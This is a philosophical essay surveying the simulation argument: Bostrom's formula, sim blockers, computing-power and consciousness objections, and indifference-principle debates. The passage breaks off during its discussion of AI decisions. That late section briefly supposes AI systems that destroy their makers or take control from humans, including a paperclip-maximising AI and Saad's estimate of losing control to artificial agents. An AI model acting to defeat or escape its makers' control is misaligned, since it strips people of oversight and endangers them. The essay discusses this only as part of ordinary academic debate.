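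Suppose that 10% of civilizations survive, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million. Then there are 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every original, and the fraction of histories that are simulated is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.999.

The fraction falls to one half when f_P × f_I × N equals 1. If each interested civilization runs a million simulations, this means that only one civilization in a million survives and is interested in running them, compared with one in a thousand in the example.

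| Civilizations that survive | Survivors that are interested | Simulations each | Simulated histories per original | Simulated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1 million | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 1 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

A million is a small number by Bostrom's estimates, since one planet-sized computer could run that many simulations in a second, or in 15 seconds once a multiplication error in his estimate is corrected. If N is a billion, the fraction is one half only if one civilization in a billion both survives and takes an interest in running simulations.

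### Three alternatives

A posthuman civilization interested in simulating its ancestors could run a very large number of simulations (N). At least one of Bostrom's three alternatives must therefore hold: almost no human-level civilizations reach a posthuman stage (f_P is close to 0), almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I is close to 0), or almost all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations (f_sim is close to 1).

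If almost no civilizations mature, ours probably won't either, though we might not die out soon. People might stay near today's level for a very long time, or fall back to a simpler way of life. If civilizations do mature but almost none are interested in running such simulations, they must be remarkably alike. Even if they all came to think the simulations immoral, they would also have to stop every wealthy dissenter from running one. Otherwise, almost everyone with the resources to run one would have to lose the desire to do so.

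The argument gives no reason to prefer any of the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says that people often accept the argument and then find it obvious which alternative is true, but they don't all pick the same one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

If exactly one alternative is true, Bostrom's even split of credence implies a chance of about one third that we are simulated. That chance is close to 0 if almost no civilizations mature or almost none are interested in running simulations, and close to 1, given the indifference principle, if almost everyone like us is simulated, so the total is about ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. Evidence about one alternative changes the credence in the others. If we learned that most civilizations mature, and had no other new evidence, the two remaining alternatives would get one half each.

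Bostrom's later statements are more cautious. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), he called a credence of about 20% in the simulation hypothesis quite reasonable. In the FAQ, he gives it a "substantial probability". He usually declines to name a number, partly because it would seem more precise than it is. Chalmers put the chance at "at least 25 percent or so" in his 2022 book *Reality+*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who quotes that figure, puts his own credence between 0.1% and 1%.

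### Sim blockers

Chalmers calls anything that would stop simulated people from outnumbering the rest a "sim blocker". Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* list six:

- Intelligent simulated people are impossible.
- Conscious simulated people are impossible.
- Simulations take too much computing power.
- Civilizations die out before they can run simulations.
- Civilizations choose not to run them.
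- Simulators avoid making simulated people conscious.

Bostrom includes only two sim blockers among his alternatives, dying out and choosing not to simulate. He assumes that consciousness and computing power would not be obstacles. Chalmers finds this division fairly arbitrary, because an uncertain assumption weakens the case that we are simulated just as much as an uncertain alternative does. He prefers to conclude that we should be highly confident that either we are simulated or there is a sim blocker.

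He also raises a possibility that the formula leaves out. A mature civilization might settle other planets with biological people who re-enact its history, or build robots with experiences like ours. If it made enough of these people or robots, most people like us would be unsimulated even though simulations were common. Bostrom can answer that simulated people would need far fewer resources, but this is another assumption.

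The longer list also shows that the figure of one third has little support, because it expresses ignorance about three particular alternatives and changes when they are listed differently. Someone who divided their credence evenly among Chalmers's six sim blockers and the simulation hypothesis would give the hypothesis one seventh. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom made a similar criticism of another researcher's calculation, saying that one could "get any result one wishes" by dividing up the possibilities differently.

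### Whether simulated people would be conscious

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on something specifically biological, such as the electrical oscillations that arise as ions cross the membranes of nerve cells. He argues that a computer could represent those oscillations without having them. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) also rejects the usual reasons for believing in substrate independence. If he is right, we might still be biological brains connected to a virtual world, as in *The Matrix*, but we could not be part of the program. Bostrom's argument needs people who are part of the program, because those are the people a civilization could easily create in huge numbers.

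Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer do affect one another, so a simulated oscillation has a real pattern of cause and effect. He thinks the pattern is what matters. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with devices that did the same job, the person would go on behaving normally, and Chalmers finds it unlikely that their experience would fade unnoticed. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could replace neurons like this without changing the person's behaviour.

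Chalmers suspects that such replacements may become real in the coming decades and provide evidence. That evidence would be hard to interpret, because devices that preserved everything a person does would also preserve what the person says about their experience, whether or not the experience remained.

Godfrey-Smith calls his own view speculative, so Chalmers asks what follows if Godfrey-Smith gives 10% credence to the possibility of conscious, humanlike simulated people, and 10% to the claim that civilizations would create many of them. If the two are independent and there are no other obstacles ("sim blockers"), the credence that most humanlike beings are simulated is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Chalmers considers that enough to take the hypothesis seriously. The 10% figures are illustrative, and each further sim blocker would lower the result.

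In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The experts' median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that somebody will eventually create one, and 50% that this will happen by 2050. They thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

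Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They told participants to count only minds created by our own civilization and to ignore any simulators of our universe, so the answers are not estimates of how likely the simulation hypothesis is. But some of the reasons participants gave for expecting no digital minds match Bostrom's alternatives to that hypothesis. For example, a catastrophe might come first, or people might decide on ethical grounds not to create them.

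The 90% figure supports treating substrate independence as likely but not certain. Suppose somebody would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of one third if they were sure that simulated people could be conscious. They should lower that to 30% if they are only 90% confident in that assumption, and to about 3% if they are 10% confident. This one assumption could account for most of the disagreement between Chalmers and a committed sceptic.

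### Energy and computing power

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that physics rules the simulation hypothesis out, at least if the simulators live in a universe like ours. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from two physical limits. The surface area of a region limits how much information it can contain, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. From these he calculates the cost of three simulations:

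| What the simulators reproduce | Bits of information | Energy needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | Over 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | Roughly the mass of a whole star cluster, converted into energy |
| The Earth in reduced detail | 1.65 × 10^51 | About two minutes of the Sun's output |

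Simulating the full-detail Earth would take about the same energy again at every time step. The level of detail in the last row comes from neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet. The most energetic neutrino physicists have detected corresponds to a length of about 10^-21 centimetres, and Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would conflict with that observation.

Bostrom's estimate is so much lower because he counted the operations in human thought, while Vazza counted the bits needed to describe a physical Earth. A single snapshot of Vazza's reduced Earth contains about 100 trillion times as many bits as there are operations in Bostrom's high estimate for all human thought, even after correcting Bostrom's multiplication. If each of those operations erased one bit at Vazza's minimum energy cost, simulating all human thought would take about 4 × 10^14 joules, which a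 one-gigawatt power station produces in less than five days. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, though a mature civilization would also have many more power stations.

Bostrom replies in the FAQ that Vazza's criticism misses the point, because simulators need to produce only what the people inside would notice. Many video games create scenery only where a player goes. Simulators could likewise make up a neutrino detector's readings without tracking neutrinos through the Earth. Vazza partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a simulator could give astronomers fake data from space with modest extra computation, but he does not explain why the same approach would fail for neutrinos. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post about a published response to Vazza, accepts that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar one, but says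 that this does not affect Bostrom's basic premise.

The estimates of computing power also come from our own physics, which might be no guide to the world outside if we are simulated. Bostrom answers that if we are simulated, his third alternative is true, and if we are not, our physics is a sound guide to what real civilizations can build.

The roboticist Alan Winfield objects that a simulation always uses more energy than the thing it simulates. He calculates in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* that the program AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as the Go champion Lee Sedol when it beat him in 2016. Simulating the nervous system of a tiny worm takes about 2,000 times the energy the worm uses.

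Even if Winfield is right about this, it may not make much difference to the argument. Suppose that every simulated person used 50,000 times as much energy as a living one. By Bostrom's count of people and years, simulating all of human history would then take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two seconds. A full brain simulation on the computers of 2016 would have used much more energy than a game of Go, but the Sun gives off enough energy to allow for a figure far higher than 50,000.

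Winfield raises a different problem. When writing simulators, he found that each small gain in realism takes more programming and computing than the last. A civilization might therefore find the first convincing simulation extremely hard to build, however much energy it had. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do the work. Once the first simulation was built, further runs would take much less effort, so the difficulty is more likely to reduce the number of civilizations that start running simulations than the number of simulations each one runs.

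Simulated civilizations might run simulations of their own, and all of these would ultimately depend on the same original computers. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses this to argue that mature civilizations would choose not to simulate conscious people. By doing so, any civilization that could not rule out being simulated would risk overloading the computer it ran on or alarming whoever controlled it, and could be shut down. Harris thinks that civilizations old enough to have this technology would be careful about threats to their survival.

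This is a good reason for caution, but it would keep the simulated fraction low only if caution were almost universal, because the few civilizations that ignored the danger could still create most of the people like us. If 10% of civilizations survive and each interested one runs a million simulations, the formula still gives a simulated fraction of one half when all but one in 100,000 of the survivors hold back.

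### The error in the formula

The formula contains a mistake that went unnoticed for years. It works only if civilizations that run simulations have, on average, about as many people in their early history as civilizations that don't. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) showed that without this condition, all three alternatives can be false at once.

Suppose ten civilizations each mature after a billion people have lived in them, and each then runs 1,000 simulations of its own history. That makes 10 trillion simulated people. An eleventh civilization never matures, but lasts so long that 1,000 trillion people live in it. Ten of the eleven civilizations mature and run simulations, so the formula gives a simulated fraction of 0.999. The true fraction is about 0.01, because nearly everyone lived in the eleventh civilization.

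Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs. One is to assume that the average early population of civilizations that run simulations does not differ from that of other civilizations by an astronomically large factor, such as a million. If civilizations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they mature, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to violate this assumption. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, and the species would probably have died out or matured by then.

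The other repair is to count only people at our point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki suggested ranking the people in each history by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, and counting only the person ranked one billionth. A civilization has at most one such person, however long it lasts, so a huge population elsewhere in its history doesn't affect the count.

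Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found mistakes in both repairs when he tried to put them into formal logic. In the worked proof of the population repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki accidentally used a different assumption from the one they stated. With the stated assumption, and 99% as the standard for "almost certainly", the proof works only if a "significant number" of simulations means about 0.99 trillion. The original proof had seemed to need only about 9,900.

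The repair that counts people at our point in history has a subtler problem, because it uses only our birth rank. We also know that we live on a single planet with enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilization. If people in that position are more common in civilizations that die young, fewer of them are simulated than birth rank alone would suggest.

Wehr accepts that the corrected arguments are valid, but thinks that vague wording made the originals seem more impressive than they were. It is easier to believe that some mature civilizations would run a "significant number" of simulations than that they would run a trillion, because it is unclear why anybody would want to run that many. They would have enough computing power, since one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers could run a trillion histories in about six months, even using the corrected high estimate of the computation required.

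He therefore restated the argument with much smaller numbers. Suppose that most mature civilizations run at least 200 ancestor simulations, and that people in our position are at least as common in those civilizations as in the rest. Then either humanity has at least a 99% chance of being destroyed before it matures, or we are more likely than not to be simulated. However, this version needs a majority of mature civilizations to reach its threshold, while the trillion-simulation version needs only one in 100. Wehr suspects that most would run fewer than 200, because wealthy individuals would gain too little from the expense and most people would find it deeply unethical to recreate history's suffering.

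## From counting simulated minds to believing one is simulated

Suppose we knew that 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Concluding that each of us should be 99% confident of being simulated would still take a further step, because the figure describes a whole population, and any one member may know things that it leaves out.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom took this step using a "bland indifference principle". If a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no information that makes our own experiences more or less likely to be simulated than other people's, then our credence that we are simulated should be x. He compared being simulated to carrying a genetic marker. If 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, and you haven't been tested for it, your credence that you carry it should be 60%.

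Under this principle, someone who takes seriously the possibility that almost everyone like us is simulated can't be sure that they are one of the rare exceptions. Someone who is 70% confident that either almost no civilizations mature or almost none run ancestor simulations has to give about 30% to the remaining alternative, that almost everyone like us is simulated, and nearly all of that 30% to being simulated themselves. The principle doesn't determine how likely it is that simulated people are in the majority.

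### Evidence we already have

The comparison with a genetic marker works only if we don't already have evidence that settles whether we are simulated, as a test result would settle whether we have the marker. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguished four readings of the principle. He argued that two are false, a third does not lead to the argument's conclusion, and the fourth leads to it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to accept. One of his worries was that our evidence may include the fact that we have eyeballs. If simulated people have none, that evidence already shows that we are not simulated.

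Bostrom (2005) replied in *The simulation argument* that if we knew that nearly everyone like us was simulated, we should stop trusting our senses about one narrow matter, how we are physically made. Chalmers makes the same point with the example of a zoo. Seeing a zebra is normally good evidence that a zebra is there, but not for someone who knows that most zoos use holograms. This is a good answer to the worry about eyeballs, because anyone who grants that 99% of people with such perceptions are simulated has a specific reason to doubt their own.

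It is less clear that we can doubt our eyes and still trust our physics. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, identified three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- We have no evidence for anything that would show whether we are simulated, such as that we have two real, physical hands.
- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computing.

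Bostrom needs the first assumption to show that civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations, and the second for the comparison with the marker. He therefore has to reject the third, which oddly leaves him more certain about planet-sized computers than about his own hands.

Birch considers the defence that computing might have the same limits whatever a computer is made of, so that even simulated computers would be a good guide to them. He answers that the limits depend on the available materials and the laws of physics, both of which might be different outside the simulation. The computers around us set a minimum, because any machine that simulates us must be powerful enough to run them too. But that minimum is low, since nobody has built a planet-sized computer.

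The other possible reply is that our physics is a sound guide unless we are simulated. Birch thinks this is too weak to support the conclusion, and he changes the genetic case to show why. In his version, you hear that 60% of people carry the marker, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything, so he sees no reason why your credence that you are one should still be at least 60%.

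The arithmetic here supports Bostrom, provided you have learned only that either you carry the marker or the figure is right. If the figure is right, you have a 60% chance of being a carrier. If it is wrong, you are certainly a carrier. Your credence that you are a carrier should therefore be at least 60%. Birch's doubt survives if hearing "60%" is itself evidence about whether you are a carrier. If carriers usually hear "5%", for example, someone who hears "60%" is probably not a carrier. Similarly, if simulated people rarely saw a world that looked capable of supporting vast simulations, seeing one would be evidence that we are not simulated. Birch's objection therefore defeats an argument that accepts our evidence about physics while doubting our evidence that we have hands, but it only weakens one based on how likely simulated people are to have evidence like ours.

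### Ten people in white rooms

*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) builds that more careful argument using imaginary cases. In one, you wake up in a white room with a 3 written on your hand. A sign says that God created nine simulated people and one original person, put each in a white room with the same sign, and randomly assigned each a different number from 1 to 10, written on their hand. If you believe the sign, your credence that you are simulated should be 90%. Only you have a 3, but each of the ten was equally likely to get it, so it doesn't help you work out which of them you are.

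Now suppose that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles, the original is human, and the sign says so. You look down and see human hands. If the sign is true, you are certainly the original, even though nine-tenths of the people are still simulated. The feature that distinguishes you from the others is no longer random, because it shows which group you are in.

If we believe everything in the ordinary picture of the world, our situation is like the second case. People who accept the simulation argument usually assume it is like the first, so that the details of our lives matter no more than the number on the hand. Suppose you are sitting beside your bookshelf when a trustworthy government announces that it will one day run a billion simulations of this period, but that its records will be incomplete, so no simulated person will have the same books as you. If this is true,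 simulated people will vastly outnumber original ones, but you know you are an original because you can see your books. To think you might be simulated, you have to stop believing what the government said about the books while still believing what it said about the simulations. Birch objected to this selective doubt. Carlsmith calls an argument "Type 1" if it treats the claims about computing power as likely from the start, and he thinks this objection is a reason to look for a better argument.

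Carlsmith does not think the books should reassure anybody, though. Suppose you are a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people. Each will have exactly the experiences you are having now, including seeing a button, but their buttons will not create anyone. Carlsmith says he would be uncomfortable assuming he was the original. Now suppose the scanner has a small fault and cannot copy the random specks of light in your field of vision. If the scanner works as you believe, only the original sees these specks, but it would be strange to feel safe because of them, or to become alarmed on finding a note from a student saying the fault had been fixed. The books on your shelf are no better a reason for confidence than the specks, and a Type 1 argument does not explain why.

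### Giving similar worlds similar credence

Carlsmith's "Type 2" argument depends on how much credence different possible worlds deserve before we have observed anything about our own. It does not use the estimates of computing power.

Suppose there is one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and a certain bookshelf appears in only one of the ten. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be in the original, so the ten possible worlds, one for each place the bookshelf could be, deserve equal prior credence. You would see the bookshelf in all ten worlds, so seeing it does not favour any of them. If you give 5% to being the original person beside that shelf, with nine simulations still to come, you must give a total of 45% to the other nine worlds, in which you are simulated. The mistake in the bookshelf case was to give credence to only one of these worlds.

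The limit becomes very strict as the ratio of simulated to original people grows. If you are 20% confident that there are 999,999 simulated people for every original one, your credence that this is true and that you are an original can be at most a millionth of that 20%, or one in five million.

The argument also applies to stranger cases. Suppose the government announces that it will simulate a billion planets of squid-people and no humans. You can see that you have human hands, but Carlsmith suspects that the announcement should not reassure you that you are not simulated. In some possible worlds, lions simulate a billion planets of humans, whose own governments falsely announce that they will simulate squid-people. You would see human hands and hear the same announcement in those worlds too, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think humans more likely than lions to be the original species.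 The squid-people in the white rooms are a harder case because their signs truthfully say that they are simulated. A world in which you were simulated would need false signs, so it would not be very similar.

The argument can work even if our evidence favors our being originals. If simulated people outnumber originals by a billion to one, and our experiences are a million times more likely for an original, the odds are still a thousand to one that we are simulated. But ordinary evidence can be stronger than that. As Carlsmith points out, very few of the world's billions of people live on any given block, yet each of us can be confident about which block we live on. A critic could therefore accept the Type 2 argument and still resist its conclusion, but would have to find something in our experience that simulated people would almost never share.

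Carlsmith remains wary of the repaired argument, partly because it is unclear when two worlds are similar enough to deserve similar credence. In an old puzzle that shows the difficulty, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than six inches, but if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer. The same problem arises if a government plans to simulate only people who are much happier than we are. To judge whether we might be the happier people in somebody else's simulation, we need some idea of how happy people are across all possible worlds, and we can't get that from the similarity between the two worlds.

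Carlsmith also worries that large numbers could overwhelm any evidence. Science might show that simulations require an infeasible amount of computing power and that an asteroid is about to end civilization anyway. But in another possible world, a civilization with far more resources runs a trillion trillion simulations of people who see exactly this evidence. Unless that second world deserves a prior at least a trillion trillion times lower, we should think we are in it. No discovery about computers could then count against the simulation hypothesis, and Bostrom's calculations would be irrelevant. A defender can avoid this by applying the argument only to worlds with equal numbers of people, since the argument doesn't determine the priors of worlds with different numbers. That works, but Carlsmith suspects it only hides the problem.

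### Thomas's expected ratio

A reader can easily resist the arguments so far by doubting that most people are simulated. Thomas (2024) tries to answer this doubt in *Simulation Expectation*. He agrees that we have little evidence for a high ratio of simulated to original people, because if we are simulated, we have never seen the world where the original people live. He therefore starts by assuming that we are originals. On that assumption, our evidence is about the original world, and it leaves some chance that our descendants will run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us. Even if that chance is small, the numbers are large enough to make the expected ratio high.

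He gives an example with two possibilities. If we are originals, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each original. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare three situations:

| Situation | Relative credence |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and we are originals | 9 |
| 100 simulated people per original, and we are originals | 1 |
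| 100 simulated people per original, and we are simulated | 100 |

The assumed chances put the first two rows in the proportion 9 to 1, and the indifference principle puts the last two in the proportion 1 to 100. Being simulated gets a total weight of 100 and being an original gets 10, so the odds are ten to one that we are simulated, even though simulations probably never happen if we are originals. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio, as long as the rest of our evidence is neutral.

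The objection he takes most seriously concerns what counts as our evidence. We seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably save computing power by making a universe that only looks that way. If our evidence includes the fact that the universe really is vast, it favours our being originals. If we respond by counting only people whose universe really is vast, hardly any simulated people qualify, and the expected ratio falls.

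Thomas offers three tentative replies. First, our evidence may consist only of how things appear, and the universe appears vast to simulated people too. Second, even if evidence can include facts about the outside world, we may not know this particular fact, because the appearances alone make it likely that we are simulated. Third, even if original people have evidence that they are original, they are badly placed to tell that they have it, so it may be reasonable for them not to rely on it. The first reply is enough for anyone who thinks a brain in a vat has the same evidence as an ordinary person with the same experiences. For everyone else, the objection weakens the argument but does not clearly defeat it.

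Carlsmith, responding to an earlier version of the paper, objected to the starting probabilities. Suppose all the evidence indicates that nobody will ever run simulations, but expert forecasters, who assume that they are originals, allow a one-in-a-billion chance that there will be a billion billion simulations. The expected ratio is then a billion, so the experts should conclude that they are almost certainly simulated. He finds this hard to believe and thinks the experts should revise their starting probability.

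In Thomas's example, somebody might begin with 90% credence in there being no simulations and 10% in being an original in a world full of them. The indifference principle shows that the 10% is far too high. Thomas reduces both credences, keeping their 9 to 1 proportion, and assigns a very high credence to being simulated. But the person could keep the 90% and divide only the 10%, giving about 0.1% to being an original in a world full of simulations and 9.9% to being simulated. This is consistent with Thomas's proof, because the expected ratio, on the assumption that we are originals, has fallen to about 0.11.

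*Simulation Expectation* does not directly address this objection, but a defender of Thomas could reply that, if we are originals, the change lowers the chance that people like us will ever be simulated from 10% to about 0.1%, even though nobody has learned anything new about computers or about what our descendants will want. The objection shows that we do not have to accept Thomas's conclusion, but not that his starting chances were unreasonable.

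Carlsmith describes several ways to revise one's beliefs in response to these arguments, for somebody who began 20% confident that most people like us are simulated and almost certain of not being simulated themselves:

| Response | Credence that we are simulated | Credence that most people like us are |
|---|---|---|
| No change (ruled out by the indifference principle) | About 0% | 20% |
| Move the 20% to being simulated | About 20% | 20% |
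| Do the same, but allow that simulators' computers may be unlike what we expect | About 36% | About 16% |
| Stop believing that simulated people could be the majority | About 0% | About 0% |
| Keep the chances one would give as an original, as Thomas does | About 100% | About 100% |

He does not know which revision is right. Giving up the 20% looks like deciding that the scientist's button must be broken because, if it worked, one would probably be simulated.

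A better reason for giving up the premise that simulated people are numerous is Harris's argument that civilizations unsure whether they are simulated would avoid running simulations for fear of being shut down. Harris compares this danger with nuclear weapons and climate change, where each country may gain by acting recklessly whatever the others do. With simulations, each civilization has a reason to hold back even if no other does. The argument doesn't challenge the indifference principle, so anyone who still gives the premise some credence must give nearly as much credence to being simulated.

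### Whether any credence is the right one

The same reasoning may support other strange conclusions. Some theories in physics imply that random fluctuations occasionally produce a brain with memories just like ours, and that over a long enough time such "freak observers" outnumber ordinary people. In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, Crawford (2013) builds an argument of the same form that one is a freak observer. This conflicts with the conclusion that one is simulated, and Crawford holds that evidence of this sort cannot support either. The parallel is a good reason to be suspicious of the reasoning, but by itself it does not show which step is wrong.

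Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, says that the wrong step is the indifference principle. She separates two kinds of uncertainty about where or who one is. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know what time it is, but a physical process determined when they woke, and facts about sleep can guide their guess. Someone who learns that an exact duplicate of them exists, however, could know every physical fact about both people and still not know which of the two they are. No process placed them in one body instead of the other, so there is nothing for their credence to reflect. By contrast, we can justify equal credence in the sides of a die by examining the die and how people throw it.

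People often defend the principle by saying that if all the duplicates bet in line with it, most of them will win. Adlam replies that this matters only to somebody who cares equally about every duplicate's winnings. Suppose five identical copies of you, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, sleep for a year and are each fed in proportion to their number. When they wake, before they can tell how heavy they are, all five must place the same bet on which number they have. If you care about their total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If you care about each copy in proportion to its weight, they should bet on 10. She concludes that such credences only express whom we care about, so both a high and a low credence in being simulated are permissible.

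If that is right, the scientist who is about to create a billion exact duplicates is free to be as sure as she likes that she is the original. Many philosophers would find this hard to accept, and Thomas calls the principle relatively uncontroversial among people who work on such questions. Adlam attributes the principle's appeal to a habit carried over from everyday uncertainty, where there is a process to reason about. Her explanation is plausible, but her betting example shows only that bets cannot settle the matter. Someone can still hold that it is unreasonable to be sure of being the exception when a billion others have the same grounds for thinking so.

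Her argument is also narrower than the simulation argument. It applies to exact duplicates, but the people in ancestor simulations would have different books, jobs and memories from ours. In a footnote, Adlam says that the ratio matters much less in that case, because we can ask directly whether our own experiences are compatible with being simulated. That defeats any argument that relies on the ratio alone, but the Type 2 argument also relies on prior credences. The ten worlds with the bookshelf in different places differ physically, so choosing among them means forming a belief about what the world is like, and Adlam accepts that reasons can constrain such beliefs. Her objection would defeat the inference in the scientist's button case, but in the bookshelf case the dispute is still about priors.

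## What the simulation argument implies for decisions about AI

Someone who leaves the dispute over priors open can still give the simulation hypothesis some credence, and then has to decide whether it should change what they do. Progress in AI might affect the probability that we are simulated, and that probability might affect how much we should expect the future of AI to depend on us.

### Whether better simulations are evidence

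In the popular version of the argument, computer-generated worlds keep getting more realistic, so ours is probably one of them. Elon Musk said in 2016 that the odds that we live in base reality, the original world, were "one in billions". The astronomer David Kipping told Scientific American that Musk would be right if Bostrom's first two alternatives were false, but asked how anyone could assume they were.

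Advances in AI weaken one of the sim blockers on Chalmers's list, the possibility that nobody can make intelligent simulated people. Someone who lowers their probability for that obstacle from 50% to zero should double their credence in being simulated, if nothing else changes. Anyone who already assumed, as Bostrom did, that such people can be made has nothing to revise. A machine's skill at mathematics does not settle the separate question of whether simulated people would be conscious.

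In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad forecasts large social simulations and conscious simulations separately. Unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress, he thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. He puts the chance that simulations with conscious minds become feasible at only about 60%. If they do, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that nobody runs them in large numbers. The chance that people run many conscious simulations is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The chance that they run many conscious simulations of lives like ours must be lower, because most simulations could be about something else. A more realistic game is evidence for the 90% forecast but may not be evidence for the others.

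Bostrom argues that running our own ancestor simulations would be much stronger evidence that we are in one. Thomas doubts that even finding a secret laboratory with quadrillions of simulated worlds would clearly raise the odds that we are simulated. He cites the philosopher Peter Lewis's point that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations. Suppose the original world contains 100 simulated worlds, and each of those contains 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations, so a simulated person who finds simulations in their own world is unusual.

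How the discovery should affect you depends on what you believed before it. The table assumes that all worlds have equal populations.

| What the finder believed beforehand | Credence in being simulated before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The original world runs 100 worlds, which run 100 each | 99.99% | 99% |
| An even chance of that arrangement or of no simulations anywhere | 50% | 99% |
| The original world runs 100 worlds, which run none | 99% | 0% |

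Bostrom's claim fits the second row, where the discovery rules out a world without simulations. In the third row, the same discovery proves that whoever makes it is not simulated. Whether the discovery makes it more or less likely that we are simulated therefore depends partly on whether simulators let simulated people run their own simulations, and nobody has any evidence about that.

Today's progress in virtual worlds and AI is weaker evidence than the secret laboratory would be. An original civilization on its way to maturity would make this progress, and so would the people in any faithful simulation of it. The progress therefore isn't direct evidence of whether we are in the original or a simulation. It matters only if it changes our view of what civilizations in general go on to do.

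### Whether the danger from AI makes it less likely

AI might also stop civilizations from ever running simulations. Bostrom did not consider the AI that would make ancestor simulations possible, or its dangers, in his argument. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, argued that accounting for this risk makes it less likely, under a range of plausible scenarios, that we are simulated.

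If AI destroys many civilizations but not nearly all, it only slightly lowers the fraction of histories that are simulated. Suppose there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every original without this danger. If AI destroyed nine-tenths of the civilizations that would have matured, there would still be 100 for every original, and the simulated fraction would fall only from 0.999 to 0.99. The danger matters more as a reason to think that almost no civilizations mature, which is the first of Bostrom's three alternatives. Someone who divided their credence evenly among the three, and then came to think the first twice as likely as each of the others, would lower their credence in the simulation hypothesis from one third to one quarter.

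But an AI that destroys its makers might run simulations itself. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) restates Bostrom's first alternative as extinction before anyone creates a powerful AI capable of detailed simulations. Under that wording, extinction caused by such an AI does not count, because the AI is still there afterwards. The blog post *Our Reality* imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which simulates civilizations like ours to work out what the other AIs it may meet in space will want. Saad, however, estimates that if conscious simulations become feasible, there is about a 15% chance that we will lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run them on a large scale. Cirkovic's conclusion holds only if most AIs that defeat their makers make that same choice.

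Cirkovic concluded that we should give more priority to older risks such as the misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes. A lower chance of being simulated does make physical threats more serious relative to the threat that somebody will switch the simulation off. It is harder to see why that is a reason to prioritise supervolcanoes over AI, since AI is also a physical threat, and the argument depends on the premise that it is a grave one.

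### How simulations cap the value of the far future

Many people work on AI safety partly because AI could shape everything that comes after us, which could be an enormous amount. The simulation argument weakens that reasoning, because people in a short-lived simulation have no far future to shape. Brian Tomasik (2016) estimates how much it weakens it in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*.

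Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, and N the amount that a civilization's computers produce once it spreads through space. If we are originals, near-term work can affect E, and far-future work can affect N. Tomasik multiplies N by two further numbers. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, since future minds might feel more intensely and be easier to help. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing anything so distant. The advantage of far-future work is then

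far ÷ near = T × D × N ÷ E

This grows without limit as N grows, so a large enough future outweighs any difficulty in reaching it.

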